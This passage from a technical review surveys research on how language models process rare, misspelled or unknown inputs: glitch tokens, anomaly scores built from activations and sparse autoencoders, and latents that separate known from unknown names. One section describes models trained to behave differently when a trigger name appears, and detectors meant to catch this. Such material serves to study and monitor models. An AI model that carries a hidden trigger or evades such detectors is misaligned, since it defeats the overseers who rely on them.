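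Most of that difference probably comes from the tests. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy in a single answer. Land and Bartolo prompted with only 2,540 tokens, and cleared a token if the model gave it at least a 1% chance under any of three easy prompts. One of Tang and colleagues' examples from Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure", the tail of "Infrastructure", which looks much like the "merely confused" tokens of 2023. Llama 3.1 70B also has about 6,000 fewer glitch tokens than the 8B model with the same tokenizer, so the tests partly measure the model's skill at spelling and counting. The weights are a better guide to which tokens were rare in training, while Tang and colleagues' test is more useful for finding strings that will cause trouble in practice.

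Users still report glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues cite reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these are individual accounts, and outsiders cannot run the weight-based check on closed models.

### Do any neurons respond to rare tokens?

The indicators so far are properties of the weights, whereas a detector that works while the model is running has to use the activations. *GlitchProber* (2024) describes a detector that records attention scores and MLP activity in the middle layers for a small sample of tokens already labelled as glitches, then uses these to classify the rest of the vocabulary. This shows that some glitch tokens are detectable in the activations as well as in the embedding table. But the labels are based on the model's misbehaviour, so the classifier could be detecting disrupted processing rather than the token's rarity.

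Two studies from September 2025 looked for individual neurons that specialise in rare tokens. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers inside an MLP. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, examined the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 25,088 tokens of web text. They replaced one neuron's activation $n_i$ at a time with its average $\bar{n}_i$, which changes the layer's output to

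$$\tilde{x}^{(i)} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

where $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. They then measured how much this changed the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. A neuron's influence is the average size of that change, whether the prediction got better or worse.

For common tokens, a neuron's influence falls with its rank according to a power law (a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales). For rare tokens, the most influential neurons, around 1% of the layer, lie above that line. Liu and colleagues call this group the plateau and its members rare-token neurons. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) again found a plateau in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, but it contained only the top 15 to 20 neurons, while 1% of that layer in GPT-2 XL would be 64.

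Both papers argue that these neurons are spread through the layer rather than forming a separate module. If they formed one, some of them should be active together in tight groups. Liu found no more grouping than among randomly chosen neurons. On a scale where higher means more clustered, the plateau neurons of GPT-2 XL scored 0.07 to 0.11 and the random ones 0.09. The earlier paper's results are less clear. It used a different measure of connection and found higher clustering among plateau neurons in all five models it lists, at 0.27 to 0.39 compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for random neurons. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against clustering because only one of the differences was statistically significant, but the results don't support that conclusion very well, since all five differences are in the same direction.

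The evidence against a dedicated attention route is somewhat better. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Both papers give exactly the same figures for this comparison, so the second doesn't count as a replication. Liu also switched off attention heads in GPT-2 XL. Removing the most important single head lowered the plateau neurons' activation by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head, so no single head seems to carry a "rare token" signal to these neurons. Removing every head in a layer lowered their activation by 45%, but almost any neuron's activation might fall if its layer lost all its attention heads.

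These experiments measure how much a rare-token neuron matters when the model predicts a rare token, so they don't show that the neuron detects rare tokens. A neuron could matter a great deal for predicting them while being just as active on common text, for instance if it adjusts the model's confidence across the whole vocabulary. The same adjustment might make little difference to common words, because they are often much more probable than the alternatives.

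One could test a neuron as a detector by recording its activation while the model reads rare and common tokens, then computing an AUROC to measure how well the activation separates the two groups. Neither paper reports an AUROC, but Liu describes a suitable control that pairs each rare token with a common one of similar length, part of speech and position in the sentence.

The studies also leave out the tokens that matter most here. Before selecting their rare tokens, Liu and colleagues removed the extremely rare ones because they behaved inconsistently, so they probably excluded tokens like "ForCanBeConverted". This left the lowest 15% by frequency. Liu's definition of rare is looser and not entirely clear. The main text uses the less frequent half of the tokens, while the appendix uses tokens with fewer than 100 occurrences in a training corpus. Either group could include a piece of a surname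 that the model has learned well.

### Asking again with another spelling

When a model gives a nonsensical answer about something whose name contains an under-trained token, it may lack the fact, or it may have stored the fact under a spelling it can process. Asking about the same thing in different tokens can show which. If the model then answers correctly, it had the fact but couldn't process the original token.

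Tang and colleagues give the example of a model that described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", a glitch token. It described an icon library when the name was written as "fort awesome". The added space made the tokenizer use ordinary tokens, which let the model give the correct answer it had already learned.

Anyone with access to the tokenizer's output can replace a glitch token without changing the text, because a string can usually be divided into tokens in several ways, even though the tokenizer always picks one. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. They compared up to eight sequences per token, kept the one that worked best on a set of practice prompts, and then repeated the three original tests. On average across the ten models, 85% of the glitch tokens now passed. Since the weights and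 the text hadn't changed, the models must already have been able to handle those strings when they were divided into different tokens.

Tang and colleagues also asked five models about entities whose names contain glitch tokens, because a model can pass a spelling test without knowing the relevant facts. The share of relevant answers rose from 43.7% to 69.3%. This net gain of about 26 points, out of a possible 56, suggests that unreadable tokens caused a good part of the failures. However, another language model judged only whether each answer was relevant to the named entity. An answer that correctly treated "fortawesome" as an icon library could pass even if it gave the wrong founding year, so the result is evidence more about recognising entities than about recalling facts.

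A researcher who wants to test whether a model knows a fact should therefore check the answer itself, and choose a question whose answer the name doesn't hint at. Once a model can read "Solid Gold Magikarp", it can guess that the name is related to Pokémon without knowing anything about the Reddit user. Asking the same question about an invented name made of similar words would show how much the model can guess from the words alone.

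If the answer stays wrong, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may have trouble reading the new spelling too. Splitting a glitch token into the two pieces that BPE had merged fixed only 38% to 44% of them in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried this, while the best of several splits fixed 85% to 89%. Splitting can also break words that worked before. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that creates "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure" as one token, and Qwen3.8-27B began to fail on that word.

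It makes sense to try several spellings of a name and have the model repeat each one before it is asked the question. The test should also include a few names whose facts the model is known to have, split into tokens in the same way. If the model still answers correctly about those names, but can only repeat the respelled name and not supply the fact, a knowledge gap becomes the more likely explanation.

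## Measuring how far an input's internal state lies from the usual

Methods for finding under-trained tokens detect one known kind of oddity. A more general approach is to record a model's activations on many ordinary texts, fit a statistical description to them, and score each new input by how poorly its activations fit. Unlike a probe, this kind of detector needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is useful when nobody can predict what they will look like. However, the score is a single number, so it can show that the model is in an unusual state but not why.

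### Mahalanobis distance

The classical score of this kind is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average in units of the usual variation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) adapted it from classifiers to models that generate text. The researcher averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text into one vector, $\bar{z}$. Doing this for many normal texts gives a mean, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The squared distance of a new text is then

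$$d^2 = (\bar{z} - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\bar{z} - \mu)$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A text that is 10 above average on the first number and average on the second has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (10/10)² = 1, which is unremarkable. If the text is instead average on the first number and 10 above average on the second, its squared distance is (10/1)² = 100. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the average is 10 in both cases.

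The formula treats normal texts as a single cloud around one centre. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that this assumption fails for text generation, where the vectors of normal inputs form several clusters. The centre can then fall in the empty space between clusters, where an odd text would get a distance near zero. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes a simple fix for classifiers, which is to measure the distance to the nearest class instead of to the centre of all the data. Language models can't use this fix directly because their training text isn't divided into classes.

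### Averages that hide the odd token

Averaging the tokens can also hide the difference between normal and odd texts, as *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows with an artificial example. Each text has two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In odd texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No odd token is close to any normal one, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance doesn't separate them.

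Their method, AP-OOD, starts from the fact that the Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions $w_j$:

$$d^2 = \sum_j \left( w_j^\top \bar{z} - w_j^\top \mu \right)^2$$

It then replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For each direction, the token vector $z_s$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_t}}$$

so tokens that lie far along the direction count for more. The method pools the tokens of all the reference texts in the same way to get the value for comparison. If $\beta$ is zero, all tokens count equally and, with enough directions, the score is the Mahalanobis distance again.

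In the artificial example, with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the two tokens of a normal text have values of 2 and −2 along this direction. The first gets 98% of the weight, so the pooled value is about 1.93. Both tokens of an odd text have a value of 0, so the pooled value is 0, and the two kinds of text are now easy to separate. AP-OOD learns its directions from normal texts alone, by making their distances small. A second term in the training objective stops the directions from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero.

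Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news articles, using other news sources, Reddit posts and casual dialogues as the odd inputs. They also tested it on an English-to-French translation model, where the odd inputs included legal texts, film subtitles and the Koran. The "missed" columns below give the share of odd inputs that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs through.

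| Score | Summarisation: AUROC | Missed | Translation: AUROC | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, input tokens | 0.884 | 39.7% | 0.710 | 80.5% |
| AP-OOD, input tokens | 0.989 | 4.7% | 0.748 | 75.3% |
| Perplexity of the output | 0.638 | 63.2% | 0.723 | 77.1% |
| AP-OOD, output tokens | 0.964 | 16.3% | 0.774 | 70.4% |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own output. The largest improvement was on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the closest to BBC news, where the AUROC on input tokens rose from 0.69 to 0.97.

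The translation results are much weaker. Even the best score misses seven in ten odd inputs, and on one set of news articles the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.49, which is no better than guessing. This may not be a failure of the detector, because the experiment labels those articles as odd for coming from a different dataset, and the model may still have translated them well.

The label is also a problem for detecting missing knowledge because it records where a text came from. A detector can get a high AUROC by recognising a publisher's style, whether or not the summary is accurate. Applying the method to large general-purpose models is harder still. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to Pythia-160M, a small model of the same general type, but they point out that developers keep their training data private, that the data covers nearly everything, and that training in several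 phases makes it unclear which distribution counts as normal.

### Odd behaviour instead of odd text

Researchers have also used the same scores to detect when a model behaves oddly on text that looks ordinary. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name such as Bob. They fitted their detectors only to activations from easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions.

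With the Mahalanobis distance, the mean AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, but results varied widely between tasks, and no detector worked on every model and task. For Llama, the AUROC averaged over all the detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic, depending on the operation. It was 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging whether a text is positive or negative, although the model had learned to behave differently for Bob on both tasks.

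In the original version of this task, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every odd one "Bob", so a detector could succeed using the name alone. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each kind of prompt and kept the test names separate from those used to fit the detector. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance then did the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and often much worse. Part of its earlier success had apparently come from the names, although the experiment was meant to measure how the model worked out its answers.

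The change from easy to hard questions could also affect the detectors. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, plotted the activations for the population questions in an earlier post. One direction separated Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones, and another separated hard Alice-like prompts from easy ones. A distance adds up departures in every direction, so a harder question can raise it even when the model behaves normally.

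### Typos and the number of active latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to describe normal activations. An unusual activation should need more latents, be reconstructed poorly, or both. Suresh and colleagues tested this on their small TinyStories model, which had almost certainly never seen a misspelled word. They trained the model on 650 million tokens, then trained an SAE for each of its eight layers on activations from the same text.

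Each typo swaps two neighbouring letters in a word, replaces a letter with one from a nearby key, or changes the capitalisation, so the word's length stays the same. Suresh and colleagues counted how many latents were active at least once in a story, using 50 stories and 50 random arrangements of typos. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more latents were active at layer 6 than when none did.

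The misspelled stories are exactly as long as the originals, since every character is its own token and the typos preserve length. Length matters because a longer input gives more latents a chance to be active. Suresh and colleagues also found a rise in Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama's tokenizer often splits a misspelled word into more tokens than the correct one, so some of that rise could come from the extra tokens.

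Suresh and colleagues call the additional latents "spurious concepts", meaning that the model picks up ideas that are not in the text. But a model trained on the web has seen many typos, so some of these latents might represent the misspelling itself or help recover the intended word, and counting latents doesn't distinguish useful ones from distracting ones.

The count also depends on the type of SAE. Many recent SAEs are top-k, which means they keep a fixed number of latents active on every token, so the count per token can't rise. Suresh and colleagues avoided top-k SAEs for this reason. Johnston and colleagues had top-k SAEs and instead counted the latents that were active on a test prompt but never on the trusted prompts.

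### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs of an unusual vector in what they call the energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the SAE's reconstruction error on this vector, divided by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, $z_i$ is how strongly latent $i$ is active, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it is active at all. A latent that is rarely active in training therefore adds a lot to the score when it activates.

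To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a token from a correctly spelled word has a typical reconstruction error, so the first term is 1.0. One latent is active, with $z = 2$ and $p = 0.2$, and adds 2 × log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 2.8. The energy score is about 3.8.

Now suppose a typo raises the error ratio to 1.4. The same latent still adds 2.8, but a rare latent with $z = 1$ and $p = 0.001$ is also active and adds log(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9, which brings the score to about 11.1. Almost all of the increase comes from the rare latent, even though it is only half as active as the common one. The formula also gives negative weight to any latent that is active on more than half of the training examples, so these latents lower the score.

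Real scores include many more latents, and the relative differences are smaller. In the TinyStories model, the mean energy was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 for the same text with typos in half the words, an increase of about 8%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean energy for TinyStories text rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos. The clean and misspelled scores overlapped more in Llama than in the small model, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to Llama's broader training text.

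They also used AUROC to compare how well the energy score and two established scores tell clean stories from misspelled ones in the small model.

| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The older method does nearly as well as the newer one when misspelling is heavy. When one word in five is misspelled, the energy score has a modest lead, but it would still rank a clean story above a misspelled one almost a fifth of the time. This may be partly because a story's score is an average over its tokens, so the clean words dilute the misspelled ones. The dilution would be worse in a long prompt with a single misspelled name, so a researcher interested in names should look at the score on the name's own tokens.

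There is some disagreement about whether the SAE adds anything to the Mahalanobis distance, but the correlations reported by the two studies measure different things. Johnston and colleagues compared the performance of whole detectors across tasks and layers. They found a correlation of 0.99 between a Mahalanobis detector and one that counts SAE latents, and suggest that most detectors based on activations end up drawing the same distinctions. A high correlation of this kind means that both detectors do well on the same tasks, but two detectors can be equally good overall and still flag different stories. Suresh and colleagues compared the scores of individual stories. The correlation between the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance was −0.07 when 20% of the words were misspelled and 0.66 when 80% were.

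The energy score has a clear advantage over detectors that depend on a single latent, because it is less sensitive to the SAE's random starting weights. SAEs with different starting weights learn different latents, but Suresh and colleagues got nearly the same distributions of energy scores from them. Scores from different layers also mostly identified the same stories as misspelled.

The energy score responds to more than typos. When Suresh and colleagues gave the small model correctly spelled text in other styles, the mean energy was 558.0 for fairly modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, the latter higher than the mean for stories with typos in half the words. Both styles are unusual for a model trained only on simple children's stories, and the score alone can't show whether the cause is spelling, vocabulary or subject matter. Suresh and colleagues also report more active latents in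 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's safety training) that succeed than in those that fail.

High-scoring stories seem to contain more for the model to learn. Suresh and colleagues divided misspelled stories into ten groups by energy and trained a separate copy of the small model on each group. Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile had a final loss more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. The small model was learning to read misspelled stories. Gains in Llama were minimal, presumably because it had already learned to do this.

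### The answers that typos cost

Llama 3.1 8B's sharp drop on MMLU with 5% of the words misspelled comes from the same study. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model that reasons before answering, also lost accuracy, falling from 91.26% to 86.45%, even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had noticed the typos.

The questions and their answers are the same in both versions, so a net loss of 15.7 points means that Llama answered at least 15.7% of them correctly with normal spelling and wrongly with typos. Lucky guesses can't explain a net loss this large, because a model that guessed both times would gain about as many correct answers as it lost. Llama could therefore answer the questions behind the loss, but the typos prevented it from doing so. A high energy score on those questions indicates unusual spelling and worse performance, but it doesn't mean the model lacks the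 fact.

It is less certain that the additional latents cause the errors. Both rise with the share of misspelled words, but so would anything else that typos increase. A better test would hold the number of typos fixed and check whether the model does worse on questions with higher scores.

Some of the drop in MMLU scores may also occur because typos disrupt recall of memorised questions. The benchmark has been public for years, so models may have seen its exact wording in training. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that appear in training data. With 75% of the words misspelled, Llama's score fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, and GPT-4o mini's from 65.3% to 59.5%. Llama's 7.4-point drop was less than half its drop on MMLU with a far lower rate of typos. The number of active latents still rose, by up to 10.2%.

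The accuracy lost to typos also varies a lot between models. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested four models on MMLU with a different typo program. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both scored 69.2% on clean questions. At the lowest typo rate, 0.1, Llama fell to 58.7% and Qwen only to 68.6%. ChatGPT-5.2 fell from 85.7% to 84.9% at that rate, and to 80.8% at a rate of 0.7. The sharp drop at low typo rates may therefore be partly a weakness of the Llama models. *LANTERN* (2026) also reports that MMLU accuracy falls with more typos, but on the harder MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 2B stays close to its original score with half of the text perturbed. This may be because a small model answers few of those questions correctly even without typos, so its score can't fall far.

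*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs differ from those in training, from semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and labels differs. A typo is a covariate shift because it changes how the question looks but not the right answer. A knowledge gap need not be either kind of shift. The Obama prompt, for example, has common wording and an answer that hasn't changed. The energy formula also gives no reason to expect a high score for it, since the latents for a famous name and an ordinary sentence should be fairly common.

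The score for "Wilson Brown" is harder to predict. The words are ordinary, but if the model has a latent for unknown names and that latent is rarely active, it will add to the score. If it were active on 2% of training tokens, it would add about 3.9 at $z = 1$, which is easy to miss in a total of several hundred. A researcher looking for unknown names would do better to read that latent directly.

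Suresh and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage, so the model had to read the answer rather than recall it. The passages were either clean text or automatic speech transcripts full of misheard words. The model gave exactly the right answer 59.97% of the time with clean passages and 49.45% with transcripts. They then trained small add-on weights that moved the SAE activations for transcripts towards those for clean text. Accuracy on transcripts rose to 58.33%, which they describe as nearly closing the gap to the original model's accuracy on clean text.

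But the same add-on weights also raised accuracy on clean passages, to 67.88%. The accuracy gap between clean passages and transcripts shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from undoing the effects of the noise. It may have come from something more general, such as giving answers in the expected format. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the training helps, but weak evidence that the unusual activations caused the errors.

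### Whose normal?

A more basic objection is that the energy score compares an input with the SAE's training text, which may not resemble the language model's training text. Both $s$ and every $p_i$ come from the SAE's training data. This makes no difference for the TinyStories model, because the model and its SAEs were trained on the same stories. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, however, was trained on a million conversations between users and chatbots, a tiny and narrow sample compared with Llama's own training text. A legal contract could get a high score because it is unlike a chat, even if Llama was trained on thousands of contracts.

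Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) give a sense of the size of this effect in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE for Qwen2.5 7B on educational web pages and measured how much of the variance in the model's activations it could reproduce. It reproduced 72% on general text of the same kind, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian. The unexplained share was therefore 54% on Russian, almost twice the 28% on general text. If the activations vary about as much in both, the first term of an energy score would also be almost twice as large on Russian.

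To test whether the problem came from Qwen or the SAE, they trained a second SAE, with 1,024 latents, on the first one's errors on Russian text. Together, the two SAEs reproduced 73% of the variance, about the same as on general text. Qwen's activations on Russian therefore had considerable regular structure that the first SAE hadn't learned. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B did almost as well on Russian (66%) as on general text (67%), which also suggests that the problem was the particular SAE and not Russian.

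The mismatch can cause missed detections as well as false alarms. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on medical text with general ones, and notes that general ones often lack latents for concepts that matter to a task, such as a chat model's refusals. If an SAE hasn't learned a latent for unknown names, the second term of the energy score can't use it to detect them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) cites earlier work in which detectors built on SAE latents performed worse when the model, the SAE and the detector were trained on text in different formats.

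The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, since $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from whatever texts the researcher chose as normal. But computing a new mean and covariance takes far less work than training a new SAE. With an existing SAE, one can recompute $s$ and the $p_i$ on clean text of the kind the detector will be used on. This corrects the baseline for a contract or a Russian news story, but it can't add latents that the SAE never learned.

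Comparing the same text with and without typos avoids most of the problem, because the subject and style stay the same. No such comparison exists for unknown facts, because there is no way to remove a fact from a question and leave everything else unchanged. The nearest substitute is to compare matched known and unknown names, and to check that the SAE reconstructs both about equally well before interpreting the latents.

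## Finding directions that separate known from unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for individual latents rather than combining many into one score. They searched a very large set for latents that are active on names the model knows well or on names it knows little about, but not on both. They then tested whether these latents affect the model's answers.

They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For the Gemma models they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind (2024) trained, covering every layer of both models. The SAEs have over 30 million latents in total, though many probably overlap.

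### Sorting names by the model's own answers

The names and their attributes come from Wikidata.

| Type | Names | Attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

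The researchers turned each attribute into a sentence for the model to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They accepted an answer if it roughly matched the Wikidata entry. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped names with exactly one correct attribute.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that this produces some wrong labels, but they wanted only a reasonable division of the names. For example, a model may guess attributes of something it has no information about, or it may have learned a lot about a name but not the particular attributes they asked for.

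Guessing leads to wrong labels more often for types of names with more attributes. Suppose a model knows nothing about a name but still guesses each attribute correctly 20% of the time. With three attributes, as for players, it gets at least two right about 10% of the time. With six, as for films, it does so about 34% of the time, so a much larger share of unknown films than unknown players would end up in the known group. For cities, the problem is that known names can be left out, because three of the four attributes are figures that few people could recite. A model could know a city's river, cathedral and football club but get only the country attribute right, which would exclude the city from the dataset.

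Half of the names served to find the latents, 10% to tune settings such as the steering strength, and 40% for testing.

### The separation score

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, ran each layer's SAE on it, and noted which latents were active, meaning their activation was not zero. In Gemma Scope's SAEs, a latent's activation is exactly zero unless it passes a threshold that the SAE learned during training.

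The separation score of latent $j$ for unknown names is

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the latent is active. For known names, the subtraction goes the other way. If a latent is active on 150 of 200 unknown names and 10 of 200 known ones, its score is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. A latent that is active on every unknown name and no known name scores 1, and one that is equally common in both groups scores 0.

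For a detector that is either on or off, a score of $s$ corresponds to an AUROC of $(1 + s)/2$, so a score of 0.70 corresponds to 0.85. But latents with the same score can perform very differently in use. The last column of the table assumes that 5% of the names are unknown.

| Active on unknown names | Active on known names | Score | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0% | 0.70 | 100% |
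| 75% | 5% | 0.70 | 44% |
| 95% | 25% | 0.70 | 17% |

Using such a latent as a warning therefore requires knowing both shares, not only the difference between them. The score also doesn't measure how strongly a latent is active, which might separate the groups better than whether it is active at all.

### One latent for four kinds of name

A latent could score well on players for a reason that has nothing to do with knowledge, such as a tendency to be active on certain kinds of surname. To make this less likely, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that work on all four types. They gave each latent the lowest of its four scores and chose the one whose lowest score was highest:

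$$\text{unknown latent} = \arg\max_{\ell, j} \; \min_{t} \; s_{\ell,j}^{\text{unknown},\,t}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ the type of name. With some invented scores, the choice looks like this:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Latent B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

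Latent A has the better average, but the rule picks latent B because A hardly works on cities.

To find latents specific to names, the researchers also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile. This removes latents that respond to a broad class of text, but it wouldn't remove a latent for odd spellings, because oddly spelled words make up far less than 2% of most text. On a sample of web text, Gemma 2 2B's selected known latent was active on about 0.6% of tokens and its unknown latent on about 0.5%. Llama's unknown latent was active on 2.6%, which is over the limit, but the researchers had applied the limit to different text.

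### Where the latents are, and a test on new songs

In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores for all four types of name rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then stay roughly level. The latents that work on every type are concentrated in the middle layers, while those in earlier layers are more specialised and separate the names less well. The top known latent is at layer 13 and the top unknown latent at layer 15, out of 26 layers, according to the figures in Ferrando and colleagues. The best latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are also in the middle layers.

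This timing fits the three-step account of recall and a signal about wording equally well. A model can detect that facts are missing only after the step that would load them, but it also has to join the pieces of a name before it can match the whole name to anything.

Picking the best of so many latents tends to overstate how well it performs, so the result needs checking on other material. Ferrando and colleagues checked it on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which they give as August 2024.

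| Model | Known latent active | Unknown latent active | Neither active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | At least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | At least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | At least 10% |

(The last column follows from the other two.) The unknown latent is active more often than the known one in all three models, as expected. The test doesn't use labels made from the models' answers, so lucky guesses aren't a problem. But the unknown latent misses nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. For many of these songs neither latent was active, so an inactive unknown latent doesn't mean that the model recognises the name.

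In Gemma 2 9B, the known latent was active on more than a fifth of the songs, although the model's training data can't have covered them. One likely reason is that songwriters reuse titles. The researchers acknowledge that some of the titles may appear in the training data.

### Steering a chat model into declining

The Gemma SAEs were trained on the base models, which only learned to continue text. Google then trained chat versions to answer questions and to decline some that they would probably get wrong. Ferrando and colleagues wanted to know whether directions found in the base model would affect whether the chat model declined to answer. If so, chat training had probably made use of a signal already present in the base model.

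The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and counted the answers that contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". During each run, they added a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. For comparison, they did the same with ten randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength.

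Adding the unknown direction made the model decline almost 100% of the questions for all four types of name, including questions it could normally answer. The unmodified model said that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but the steered model replied that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces. The fact was still in the weights, so this signal alone can make a model decline a question even when it has the answer.

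They also removed the direction from the model, by changing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^\top d$$

This subtracts the part of each row that lies along $d$ (a row vector of length 1), so no layer can write in that direction. The model then declined far less often, which suggests that the chat model normally relies on this direction when it declines. Removing the direction gives better evidence about ordinary behaviour than adding it, because removal needs no large artificial push. But the direction could also carry other information, which the removal would delete.

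Adding the known direction had a weaker effect, only slightly reducing how often Gemma 2 2B declined questions about unknown names. It could still cause a hallucination. When asked for Wilson Brown's birth date, the steered model described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the known direction didn't make the model decline less often, and adding the unknown direction had effects similar to those in Gemma 2 2B, but smaller.

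The reverse effect may be weak because the two latents are separate directions, so adding the known one doesn't remove the unknown one. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) instead used a single direction, running from unfamiliar to familiar, in the newer Gemma 4 12B. Pushing well-known names far enough towards unfamiliar made the model decline every question, and pushing unknown or invented names towards familiar made it decline none. The choice of direction may therefore explain the weak reverse effect, though the two studies also used different models.

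Results with the 2024 latents depend on the strength of the push, as the answers to one question show. Leo Barnhorst is a basketball player whom Gemma 2 2B doesn't know. Without steering, it claimed that he was born in Berlin. As the researchers increased the strength of the unknown direction, the model gave these answers:

| Strength | Answer about Barnhorst's birthplace |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
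| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to such information |
| 400 | No information found about the player |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to give details |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800 to 1,000 | Changes the name to "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |

At strengths above 1,000, the output started to break down. The main experiments used strengths between 400 and 550, so a more stable range of 200 to 300 might have been enough for this question. The answer at 700 was a request for the correct spelling, which one might expect if the direction represented "this name looks wrong", but it is only one answer at an extreme strength.

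### Less attention to unknown names

To see how the latents might affect recall, Ferrando and colleagues first located the parts of Gemma that carry attributes from a name to the answer. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. For example, the model reads "LeBron James joined the" in one run and "Wilson Brown joined the" in the other. The researchers copy one activation from the James run into the Brown run and measure how far the prediction moves from "Warriors" towards "Lakers". An activation that moves the prediction most of the way on its own must carry much of the relevant information.

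They found roughly the mechanism that Geva and colleagues had described in older models. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads, at layers 18 and 20, move attributes of several types of name to the end of the prompt. The heads extract words such as "Raptors" and "NBA" for Kawhi Leonard, "Westfalen" and "Germany" for the German city of Detmold, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

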